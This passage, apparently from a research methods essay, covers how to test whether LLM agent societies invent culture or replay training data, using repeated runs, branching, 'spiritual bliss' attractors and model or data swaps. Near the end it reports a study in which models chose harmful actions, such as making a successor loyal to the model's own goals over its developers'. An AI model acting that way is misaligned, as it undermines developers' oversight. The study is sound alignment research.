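In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tried something closer to Teo's idea on a much larger scale. They combined variations of the 11–20 game's rules into 883,320 games. Some rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. Manning and Horton had already written prompts that gave GPT-4o agents different depths of strategic reasoning, and had tuned the mix of agents to older human data. In the average game, these agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as agents without these prompts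 did.

This is good evidence that a model can behave sensibly in games it has almost certainly never seen, but not evidence of new behaviour, because the goal was to predict people and the prompts supplied the style of reasoning. Drawing games at random is still worth copying. An investigator who tests one hand-picked world may have chosen one with an unnoticed precedent. If the investigator instead draws worlds at random from a family defined in advance, a few precedents matter much less.

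### Societies under survival pressure

Survival worlds give agents more time and a stronger reason to drop what doesn't work. Several studies have built them, but none has yet made a familiar institution harmful and compared societies with and without contact.

*TerraLingua* comes close to this with its "inert" variant, in which agents can write texts but nobody can read them. Agents live for at most 100 time steps and die earlier if they run out of energy. In the inert variant, they still wrote an average of 3.29 texts each, 62% of the figure for the main version. This looks like a habit, but writing used no energy, so agents had little reason to stop. In another variant, each text used 10 energy, a fifth of what an agent has at the start. Combining the two variants would test whether agents stop writing when it is useless and uses energy.

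The inert societies also lasted longer, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671. The researchers suggest that the agents' task was easier because they had less to read. Readable texts were associated with more altruism and less aggression, but these results provide no evidence that the texts helped the societies survive.

*TerraLingua* also includes a world with plentiful food, where societies lasted only 419 steps. But agents there could see 20 past steps instead of one, and that change alone cut survival to 755 steps in the world with scarce food. We therefore can't tell how much abundance contributed to the shorter survival.

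Thinking itself costs energy in the world that Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, describe. A call that generates T tokens with a model of S billion parameters costs

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, so 1,000 tokens cost 30 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions and shut down when it runs out, though a donation can revive them. When the prompt told them to maximise the group's total energy, they donated to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down in the process. When it told them to maximise their own, such rescues were not part of the pattern.

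The prompt therefore supplied much of the motive for the rescues, but the rescues may still have been a bad solution. The larger models used more energy than they earned, so reviving one would usually reduce the group's total energy. A useful check would be whether donors learned to leave those models switched off.

The study can't show whether contact helps a group adapt to scarcity. One variant had half as many jobs and another had no discussion phase, but none had both. Even without discussion, agents still had some contact, because they could see what the others had recently done.

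*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares groups of agents in two environments. Groups of altruists did best in the harsh one, and mixed groups did best in the rich one. This is a useful precedent because the best social arrangement changed with the environment. But the prompts had told agents to be altruistic or selfish, so the result doesn't show whether agents could discover the better arrangement themselves.

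### Two worlds with a food store

A paired design would fill this gap. Suppose twelve copies of one model gather food for 60 days. Each can keep spare food in its own box or put it in a common store. Food in a box loses 20% of its amount every night. Food in the store loses 5% in the first world and 50% in the second. Ten units left for three nights would shrink to:

- 10 × 0.8³ = 5.1 units in a box;
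- 10 × 0.95³ = 8.6 units in the store that preserves food;
- 10 × 0.5³ = 1.3 units in the store that spoils it.

The prompts are identical in both worlds and give each agent the goal of having enough food for itself. They don't mention spoilage, sharing or villages, so agents have to learn the difference between the worlds from what is left each morning. Agents can take out only what remains of their own deposits, so none can live off the others, and the best choice is the same with or without partners. Hunger lowers an agent's score but doesn't kill the agent.

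Each world runs with and without contact between agents. With contact, agents can talk and see one another's deposits. Without it, each agent gets its own copy of the world and the same number of model calls, as in other no-interaction baselines. The outcome is the share of spare food that agents put in the store during the last 20 days.

| Explanation | Preserves, contact | Preserves, no contact | Spoils, contact | Spoils, no contact |
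|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replay a script about sharing | high | high | high | high |
| Each agent works it out alone | high | high | low | low |
| Agents learn from one another | high | medium | low | medium |
| Contact spreads a harmful habit | high | high | high | low |
| A prompt asked them to share | high | high | high | high |

The first and last rows are the same, so the investigator has to remove any line that encourages sharing before attributing the result to training. Agents that never notice the spoilage would also keep using the store in every cell. Asking the agents separately where food keeps best would show whether they had noticed.

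To measure what contact adds, let P and S stand for the shares stored in the preserving and spoiling worlds:

effect of contact on adaptation = (P − S with contact) − (P − S without contact)

If the four shares are 85%, 60%, 20% and 50%, in the order of the table, the result is (85 − 20) − (60 − 50) = 65 − 10 = 55 percentage points. The result is zero if agents replay a script and also if each works out the answer alone, so the investigator should report both differences as well as the final number. Twenty runs per cell would be a reasonable start, with each isolated group of twelve counting as one run.

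### From adaptation to culture

If all twelve agents abandon the spoiling store, each may have reacted to the spoilage on its own rather than learned the practice from the others. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that, for social norms too, similar behaviour doesn't show that agents share expectations. Investigators could ask each agent, in calls that don't affect the run, what it thinks the others do with spare food and how they would react if it did something else.

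A stronger test is to replace one agent with a copy that has an empty memory and watch what it does with its first spare food, before it has seen any spoil. If newcomers avoid the store after hearing from older members, but use it when the messages they receive come from a society in the preserving world, they have learned the practice from others.

Once newcomers have replaced all the founders, the investigator can make the store preserve food without telling the agents. Agents that keep testing the store for themselves should soon start using it. If a society keeps avoiding the store because older members warn newcomers against it, the avoidance has become a tradition that no longer benefits the group.

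If agents could die and reproduce, the population could also adapt through selection. In *TerraLingua*, offspring inherit their parent's personality with small changes. If agents that used the bad store starved, the survivors might avoid it because of inherited traits, even if no agent had reasoned about the store or taught others to avoid it. When Huynh and colleagues simulated the copying of successful models, copying favoured the model that contributed least in a population of six. In a population of 30, at moderate and high risk, it favoured one that contributed exactly its share. To exclude such selection effects, the first version of the paired experiment should keep its agents alive.

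A society that passes all these tests still might not have invented anything. Keeping food in a private box is also a human institution, so agents that abandon the store may only have switched from one familiar practice to another. To test for invention, the investigator needs a rule under which both practices fail. For example, food might spoil unless an agent other than the one that found it moves it to a different store every second night. Agents might borrow the idea of a rota from human life, but they would have to adapt it to this rule. The investigator could draw such rules at random from a large set, search for precedents before the first run, and compare the arrangements groups reach with those of lone agents managing the same stores.

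## Repeating the same society many times

A group that abandons the spoiling food store in one run might keep using it in the next. An investigator who sees only one run can't tell whether its outcome was bound to happen or an accident. To find out, the investigator can restart the society with the same model, prompts, world and empty memories, so that only the software's random choice of words and its consequences can differ.

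Suppose an investigator runs the society thirty times, and each time the agents have to agree on a day for their weekly festival. If every run ends with Wednesday, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the model's prior, a seed or the environment. If some societies settle on Tuesday and others on Thursday, each keeps its day, and the day depends on what happened early in the run, then the choice is path-dependent and the history claim is correct. If the day keeps changing within every run, the result is noise and there is no convention to explain.

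An outcome can recur in every run because of how the model reacts and still require contact between agents, as with the preferences of large naming-game groups. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers also asked single agents each version of this question 200 times, and from the answers they could predict a post's average spread over 100 runs.

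The prediction worked only when it included the number of accounts an agent followed. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts they followed had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. These agents had no memory, which makes them easier to predict than agents that build up a history.

### Eight parallel music markets

Social scientists have the same problem with hit songs, because they can observe only one history of the charts. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories by building a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site sent a fifth of them to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone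 else entered one of eight "worlds" at random and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share across all pairs of worlds. A song with 2%, 3% and 7% of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 1, 5 and 4 percentage points, or 3.3 on average.

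Two groups of people will differ a little even if nobody sees what others chose. To measure this baseline, the researchers split the independent participants into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. Songs' market shares differed significantly more between the worlds than between the halves. Popular songs also had a bigger lead over unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in the independent condition. Songs that did best in the independent condition rarely did badly in the worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. People's existing tastes limited the outcomes but didn't fully determine them, and a model's prior might act in a similar way.

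The study had two experiments with eight worlds each. In the second, the site sorted the songs by downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence. The explanation is plausible, but the share of women among the participants also rose, from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second. The researchers doubt that this had much effect.

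Differences between worlds don't show which early events caused them. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment that tested the effect of apparent popularity on 12,207 participants in a similar market. The experimenters inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. An investigator could run a similar test on an agent forum by swapping the vote counts of two slogans.

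### Counting runs instead of agents

Salganik and colleagues needed only one independent group because its members could not influence each other. In the other worlds, one early download could affect hundreds of later choices, so the choices of 700 visitors were not independent tests of a song's appeal. Agents in one run also share a history, which is why Zheng and colleagues compared averages for whole runs in SocCogEval.

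A standard formula shows how much information is lost by counting agents. If R runs have n agents each, and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run, the agents are worth about

nR / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. For 20 runs of 12 agents, that is 240 if ρ is zero, 37 if ρ is 0.5 and 20 if all the agents in a run always agree. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single run, so even the 500 agents in *Project Sid* count as one observation of a society.

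Averages across runs can also mislead. If half the societies hold their festival on Tuesday and half on Thursday, the average day is Wednesday, which none of them chose. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated Reddit-like forum and argues that researchers should describe the variation between runs instead of averaging it away.

Ten runs are enough to reveal large differences but not to show that an outcome is inevitable. If all ten end the same way, the true share of runs that would end differently could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With thirty identical results, that limit falls to about 10%.

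Repeating a simulation with one prompt also doesn't show how the agents would behave if the prompt were worded differently. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran each version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma 30 times. When they rewrote the same persona in a more descriptive style, cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Thirty consistent runs with only one of the wordings would have given a false impression of how this persona behaves. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the rewording changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so contact between agents magnified its effect, although with DeepSeek contact reduced it.

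### Ten runs of a fifty-agent world

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough repetition of a free-form agent society so far. Its fifty agents ran on the same Qwen model but had different personas. They had no assigned task and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. At set times, they saved a copy of every agent and questioned the copies outside the simulation, so the questions could not affect the run.

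All ten runs went broadly the same way, with agents contacting many others at first, then most pairs falling silent while a few stayed in contact. The researchers call a pair "sustained" once it has been in contact in seven consecutive hours, and reading the other agent's post counts as contact. The term overstates how long contact lasted, since a sustained pair had an 81% chance of still being in contact an hour later, which means about four more hours on average if that chance stays constant.

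Of 37 measurements, such as network density and the chance that a pair of agents falls silent, 32 were stable across the ten runs. A measurement counted as stable if its standard deviation was less than 71% of its average, which is a loose criterion. Most varied much less than that, with a median of 17% among the 31 measurements that the researchers plotted. The five that failed measured whether agents preferred similar partners, such as those from the same region, and their averages were close to zero. A measurement with an average near zero will almost always fail this test, so these failures are weak evidence of instability and suggest instead that the agents had no such preference.

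Runs can have similar totals even when different pairs form, so Alisch and colleagues also checked whether the same pairs formed again. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained in each run. The researchers compared how often pairs repeated with two chance baselines. One treats every pair as equally likely. The stricter one keeps each agent's number of sustained partners in each run but shuffles who the partners are, because two sociable agents would often pair up even without particularly liking each other.

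| Runs in which a pair became sustained | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected with shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| at least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| at least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| at least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| at least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Of the 544 pairs that became sustained in at least one run, 23 did so in four or more. That is nearly twice as many as the stricter baseline predicts, so something about these particular pairs seems to bring them together. But 370 pairs became sustained in only one run, so who ended up with whom mostly changed from run to run.

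The excess over the stricter baseline appeared only in this reference configuration. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more runs. The stricter baseline predicted 1.9 such pairs, and an excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7. Three other sets of personas showed no excess either, but each had only five runs, too few to detect the original effect. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, agents stayed in touch with so many others that the comparison is hardly meaningful.

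The researchers also looked for an early event that predicts which pairs last. They compared what two agents wrote in their first two hours of contact, using probes that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly a text expresses an emotion or trait. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as usual to last, while similarity between their personalities made almost no difference.

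The amount that two agents interacted in those two hours was a better predictor than tone, and once the researchers included it, tone added practically nothing. The apparent path dependence, with the tone of a first conversation shaping a relationship, may just be talkative pairs continuing to talk. A single run can also mislead. In the first Llama run, pairs with similar, strong emotions became sustained at 1.39 times the usual rate, but the average over ten runs was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

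### Swapping personas and memories

Agents start every run with the same personas but build up different memories. To measure how much persona and memory each contribute to behaviour, Alisch and colleagues ran another world with a 51st agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave this agent's memory to saved copies of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also combined the authoritarian persona with the memories of ordinary agents. Each copy then completed 40 tasks, which gave 105 measurements of its behaviour.

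Swapping either memory or persona moved the recipient about 60% of the way to the donor, and memory moved it slightly further. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects of memory and persona might differ with other donors. The score measures distance from the average ordinary agent, so an agent could also score high by becoming unusual in some other way.

The researchers also exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, and restarted the world from its saved end state. In an unchanged continuation, Leonard's regular partner, Mary, addressed 574 messages to him in 24 hours. After the swap, she addressed 30 to the agent that now had Leonard's memories and none to the agent with his persona. Each version ran only once, so the researchers would need to repeat the runs to rule out chance.

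The same technique could test whether a custom depends on a society's history. An investigator could give an agent from a Tuesday society the memories of an agent from a Thursday society, then ask it, outside both worlds, to propose a day.

### When luck picks the winner

In the naming games, chance had less effect on which word won as groups grew. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, proposes a model of when luck decides and when bias does. It starts with agents that have no preference among the names. Each agent has a probability of using each name. A speaker picks one name according to its probabilities, and the listener moves towards it:

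new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × message

The message is 1 for the name the listener heard and 0 for the others, and α measures how strongly the listener adapts. If α is 0.2, a listener that gave two names 50% each now gives 60% to the one it heard. It is therefore more likely to pass that name on, and an early lead that arose by chance can grow into agreement. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene takes over a population by chance. If speakers could send their exact probabilities instead of a single name, agents that all started at 50% would stay there.

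Tanaka then adds a small bias, h, which multiplies a speaker's odds of choosing one name by eʰ. In a group of N agents that send m names per message, the favoured name wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh / α.

The result is nearly random when Γ is much smaller than 1, and the bias determines it when Γ is much larger than 1. For example, a bias of 0.02 makes an undecided speaker choose the favoured name 50.5% of the time. If α is 0.2 and each message contains one name, that name wins in 69% of groups of 8, 92% of groups of 24 and more than 99.9% of groups of 100. Chance matters more when listeners adapt strongly and less when messages contain several names.

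GPT-4o groups choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" behaved as the formula suggests. Groups of 8 ended up with different names in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

The formula is a useful guide, but the evidence for it is limited. Tanaka also tested how quickly GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 groups agree, with five runs for each group size. The results fit the theory well, but Tanaka estimated α from the same runs. The model also assumes a constant bias, whereas Llama-3.1's preference for M over Q depended on what had happened in an agent's earlier meetings.

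### Measuring the effect of early events

A convenient measure of how much the runs differ is the entropy of their outcomes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs that end with outcome i. It is zero if all runs end the same way and 1.58 bits if three outcomes are equally common.

Suppose the investigator records, for each of the thirty festival societies, the first day anyone proposes and the day the society finally chooses.

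| First proposal | Tuesday wins | Wednesday wins | Thursday wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Thursday | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Tuesday wins 12 runs, Wednesday 10 and Thursday 8, which gives an entropy of 1.57 bits, close to the maximum. The first proposal wins in 21 of the 30 runs, compared with the 10 we would expect if it made no difference. Among runs with the same first proposal, the entropy averages 1.15 bits, so knowing the proposal removes 0.42 bits of uncertainty, a quantity called mutual information. In a sample this small, about 0.1 bits would appear by chance, which the investigator can check by shuffling the final days among the runs.

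An association with a later event is harder to interpret. If the societies in which an agent praises Tuesday on day 3 usually choose Tuesday, the praise may have persuaded the other agents, or the group may already have been leaning towards Tuesday. The investigator can separate these explanations by branching, which means saving the complete state of a run at a checkpoint, changing one thing and continuing the run many times from there.

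*WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulation tool that saves the agents' states and prompt histories after every round and can start a new simulation from any saved round. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that restarting from a saved round does not prove a cause by itself, because the study still needs repeats and controls.

In the festival example, the investigator could take a run that began with a proposal of Tuesday and continue it 20 times from just after that message, then continue it another 20 times with the message changed to propose Thursday. If Tuesday wins 16 of the first 20 continuations and 5 of the second 20, proposing Tuesday instead of Thursday raised Tuesday's share of wins by 55 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13. The investigator can then replace a message in the same way at later checkpoints. If Tuesday still wins 19 of 20 continuations when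 the change comes on day 10, the choice had probably become fixed by then.

The checkpoint has to save everything that could influence the agents, including unread notifications and the lists of accounts they follow. When Alisch and colleagues restarted a world, they did not swap the follow lists, so the agent with Jacquelynn's memories still saw Mary's posts and kept answering them. All continuations from one checkpoint share the same history, however many there are, so the investigator should branch from several runs.

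### A path-dependent urn

A society that passes these tests has a history that could have gone differently. Passing them doesn't show that the society created something, because the Pólya urn, a simple process from probability theory, passes them without creating anything.

The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles at a value that differs from run to run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority 75% of the time.

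The final majority is red in half of the urns and blue in the other half, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the first draw reduces that entropy by 0.19 bits, and changing that draw changes the odds of a red majority. But the urn only ever contains the two colours it started with. Tanaka's model works similarly when α is 1 and listeners copy what they hear. Each name's chance of winning then equals its average probability at the start, and no new names appear.

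A model's prior can supply an agent society's culture in the same way. Suppose the model has learned fifty kinds of religion from its training text. Each society might pick one at random, repeat it until everybody believes it, and keep it. One run might produce a lobster church and another a cult of the heron. These histories would be path-dependent, but every religion in them would still be a replay of the training text. Differences between runs therefore show that the societies don't all have to follow a single script, but each could still be choosing at random among many learned ones.

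To test for such a choice, the investigator can compare the societies' religions with those that lone agents produce from the same prompts. If thirty societies start thirty different churches and all thirty also appear in 1,000 attempts by lone agents, an urn filled from the prior is enough to explain them. A church missing from those attempts is more interesting, but it could still come from the prior, because a religion that a lone agent produces on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given 1,000.

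## Swapping the model and its training data

To learn why a rare church is in a model's prior, the investigator has to change the model while keeping the seeds and the world fixed, because repeating the society with the same model can't show this. In Alisch and colleagues' world, for example, the pairs of agents that recurred with Qwen did not reappear when Llama replaced it.

| Swap | Question |
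|---|---|
| a base model for a chat model | Does the theme come from training as an assistant? |
| one developer's model for another's | Is it one company's product? |
| an earlier training cutoff for a later one | Could the model have read the precedent? |
| a single model for a mixture | Does agreement survive when priors differ? |
| training data with or without certain texts | Did those texts cause it? |

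Finished models with different training data usually also differ in size, skill, prompt format and how well they follow instructions. Any of these differences could explain a different result.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on tests of the models, describes what happened when two copies of Opus 4 talked without a task. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

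Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns and seldom reached the spiritual stage. The same state also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role instead of an invitation to talk freely. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns.

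Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern as a slight bias that grows as each copy builds on the other's output. In a simple version of this idea, each message multiplies the odds of a spiritual theme by r, so after n messages

odds = starting odds × rⁿ.

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 100. If r is 1.2, the theme has a probability of 3.5% after 7 messages and 70% after 30. If r is 1.1, the probability is only 15% after 30 messages. Two models can therefore seem identical in their first message and differ greatly later, so an investigator should compare models in conversations as long as those in the society.

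Anthropic says the attractor emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors", but this doesn't rule out imitation of earlier transcripts. Anthropic trained the model on public internet data as of March 2025, and the system card links to three posts about similar behaviour in other Claude models, all from 2024 judging by the timestamps in the links. People had also published long conversations between copies of Claude under the name "infinite backrooms". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic says he had expected such states to require much more steering. His surprise is evidence against a hidden seed in the prompt, but a model trained on the transcripts might need little steering.

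### Other developers' models

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models, with five conversations of 60 messages each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

The state therefore occurs in other developers' models as well as Anthropic's, but not in all of Anthropic's. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself instead of any particular model, but this is hard to reconcile with the three models out of seven that did not reach it. Their results also don't show that the other four arrived at it independently, because models trained after May 2025 may have had the system card, or the many discussions of it, in their training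 data. The classification is uncertain too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, including its own, using a list of phases that ended in spirituality and symbols.

Other work suggests that each model has its own habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. They report that each model's debates ended in a distinct region when they turned the messages into embeddings. Their score for this divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages, and they take a value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance equals

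(distance between the two averages)² + spread of A + spread of B,

so the score exceeds 1 for practically any two sets of messages, and two identical sets score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

The style ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for comments about the conversation itself, while the next-highest model scored 0.116. A third-party summary of a later Anthropic system card, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, likewise lists the conversation itself as Haiku 4.5's most common topic, at about 50%. Haiku does this in both debates and free conversation, so the debate prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

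The same summary shows that the topic changes between generations of one developer's models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), but for Opus 4.6 it was whether the models were putting on a performance (about 46%). Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, according to *Section 7* of the summary. The 35% for Opus 4 is much lower than the original 90% to 100%, probably because it counts only conversations whose main topic was consciousness, while the earlier figure counts any that touched on it.

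A model may produce reports of inner experience even without a second copy to talk to. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that led single GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep attending to their own processing. The models then produced first-person reports of experience, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. When a society of agents writes about inner lives, the theme may therefore come from the underlying models, and only the particular vocabulary from contact between agents.

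### From base model to assistant

Comparing a base model with its chat version can show what assistant training added. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave both versions of Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world. The base model scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive, and the chat model scored lower on all three. Assistant training can therefore change a model's stated outlook, but the researchers didn't compare the two versions in conversation.

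An informal Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, comes closer. Its author ran conversations on copies of the model Olmo that its developers had saved and published at different stages of training. Late in the stage where the model learns to imitate sample answers, all five conversations became exact repetitions of polite assistant phrases. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories. During reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, early versions discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of five conversations had shrunk to lines like "Just being. Together."

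These versions have the same size and original training text, so the differences probably come from the later training. This comparison is therefore cleaner than one between companies, though five conversations per version is a small sample. It also doesn't show that the later training introduced the meditative language, which may have been in the original text already and only become more likely with later training.

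Differences in prompt format can complicate comparisons between chat models and base models. A chat model takes a template with special markers for each speaker, while a base model takes ordinary text to continue. If the investigator writes "The following is a conversation between two AIs", the base model may continue with science fiction, prompted by a sentence the chat model never received. The template can affect chat models too. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* on LessWrong noticed that one Claude reply began with a marker for the human's turn, and suspected that the model was confused rather than settled into an attractor.

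To separate training from format, the investigator can run three versions of the society:

- the base model with a plain-text transcript;
- the chat model with the same transcript;
- the chat model with its usual template.

A difference between the two plain-text versions points to assistant training, and a difference between the two chat versions points to the format.

### Training cutoffs after Moltbook

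Claude Opus 4 could not have learned about Moltbook in training, because its data ended ten months before the site opened. Training data collected after January 2026 may include posts, news reports and research papers about Crustafarianism. If agents running on a model trained on this data start a lobster church, they may be reproducing Crustafarianism. Agents running on an older model can still read about Moltbook if they have web access, so the investigator has to block it.

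Models can learn to imitate earlier AI systems, such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, from text about them. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers had a range of later models write stories as Sydney, including a "Memetic Sydney". The essay *llms roleplay characters* argues more broadly that today's models, unlike the first chatbots, have a great deal of text about chatbots like themselves to learn from, and that there is some evidence this text influences how they behave.

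An investigator needs models with different training cutoffs. Telling a new model to pretend that it is still 2025 is not a substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

A newer model may also be more inclined to found religions of any kind, so the comparison needs a control religion. Suppose the investigator runs 40 societies on an older model and 40 on its successor, with no lobsters in the prompts. The older model produces two lobster churches and two heron churches, and the newer one produces 16 and four. The effect that is specific to lobsters is

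(16 − 2)/40 − (4 − 2)/40 = 30 percentage points,

with a standard error of about 11. A general increase in religion would have raised both numbers.

Specific details can be better evidence of recall than the use of lobsters. Lobsters are now obviously linked with agent software, but few models would independently invent a founder called Memeothy or a church with 64 prophets. If these details appear in a society whose prompts don't contain them, recall is the best explanation. Their absence is weaker evidence against recall, because a model can learn the general idea without retaining the names.

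### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models from scratch on historical text, which gives much stronger control than choosing among commercial models with different training cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists most of the models below, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 |
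| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | several versions, 1913 to 1946 |

The training data for these models should not include Reddit, chatbot transcripts or anything about Moltbook. If agents running on Talkie, for instance, developed a faith based on their saved notes, that faith could not have come from modern writing about AI.

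Old text also contains many scripts that agents could re-enact. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which an artificial being turns on its maker, precedes every cutoff in the table. Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers overthrow humanity, precedes Talkie's cutoff. The nineteenth century also produced many prophets, scriptures and schisms. Using a model trained only on old text can therefore rule out internet culture as a source, but not the general idea of a religion or a machine revolt. The versions of Ranke-4B allow a narrower test, since *R.U.R.* may be in the 1946 version's training data but can't be in the 1913 version's.

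Later text can get into these collections unnoticed. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model meant to be trained only on text from before 1424, whose creator later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents. Modern introductions and footnotes could contaminate an English collection in the same way.

The models' limited capability is a bigger obstacle. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that even the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions seemed to struggle with fill-in-the-gap questions. A society of such agents might never start a religion just because the agents lose track of the conversation. *Chronologic* also found that no model fully escaped a common "LLM style", so instruction training may bring back some of what using old text was supposed to exclude.

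The best control would be a model with the same size, instruction training and amount of training text, but trained on modern text. Before starting the societies, the investigator should check that both models can follow the rules, remember another agent's name and respond to the contents of a message.

### Adding and removing writing about AI

Historical models lack everything written after their cutoff, so they can't show which texts matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed only the writing about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out 9.3% of the main training documents, which removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well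 in the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
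| unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that models re-enact descriptions of AI in their training data. Adding examples of well-behaved AI also changed behavior in situations the added documents didn't cover, but adding examples of badly behaved AI did not. Much of the effect remained after the models went through the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on well-behaved examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. However, the model trained on badly behaved examples also behaved better than the unfiltered model after assistant training, so that training can reverse the effect of a text.

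The error bars cover variation from question wording, but not chance differences between training runs on the same data. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large for chance to explain, but the rise from 45% to 51% may not be. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks an action from a list might not take it in a long-lived society.

The same method could test agent religion. An investigator could train one model on invented reports of agents founding heron churches, another on invented reports of them founding lending libraries, and a third on neither. If societies on the first model founded heron churches and those on the second founded lending libraries, the institutions would have come from the reports. Training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But adding the documents only during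 the last tenth of training produced most of the improvement, so a study could start from an existing base model.

### Societies with several models

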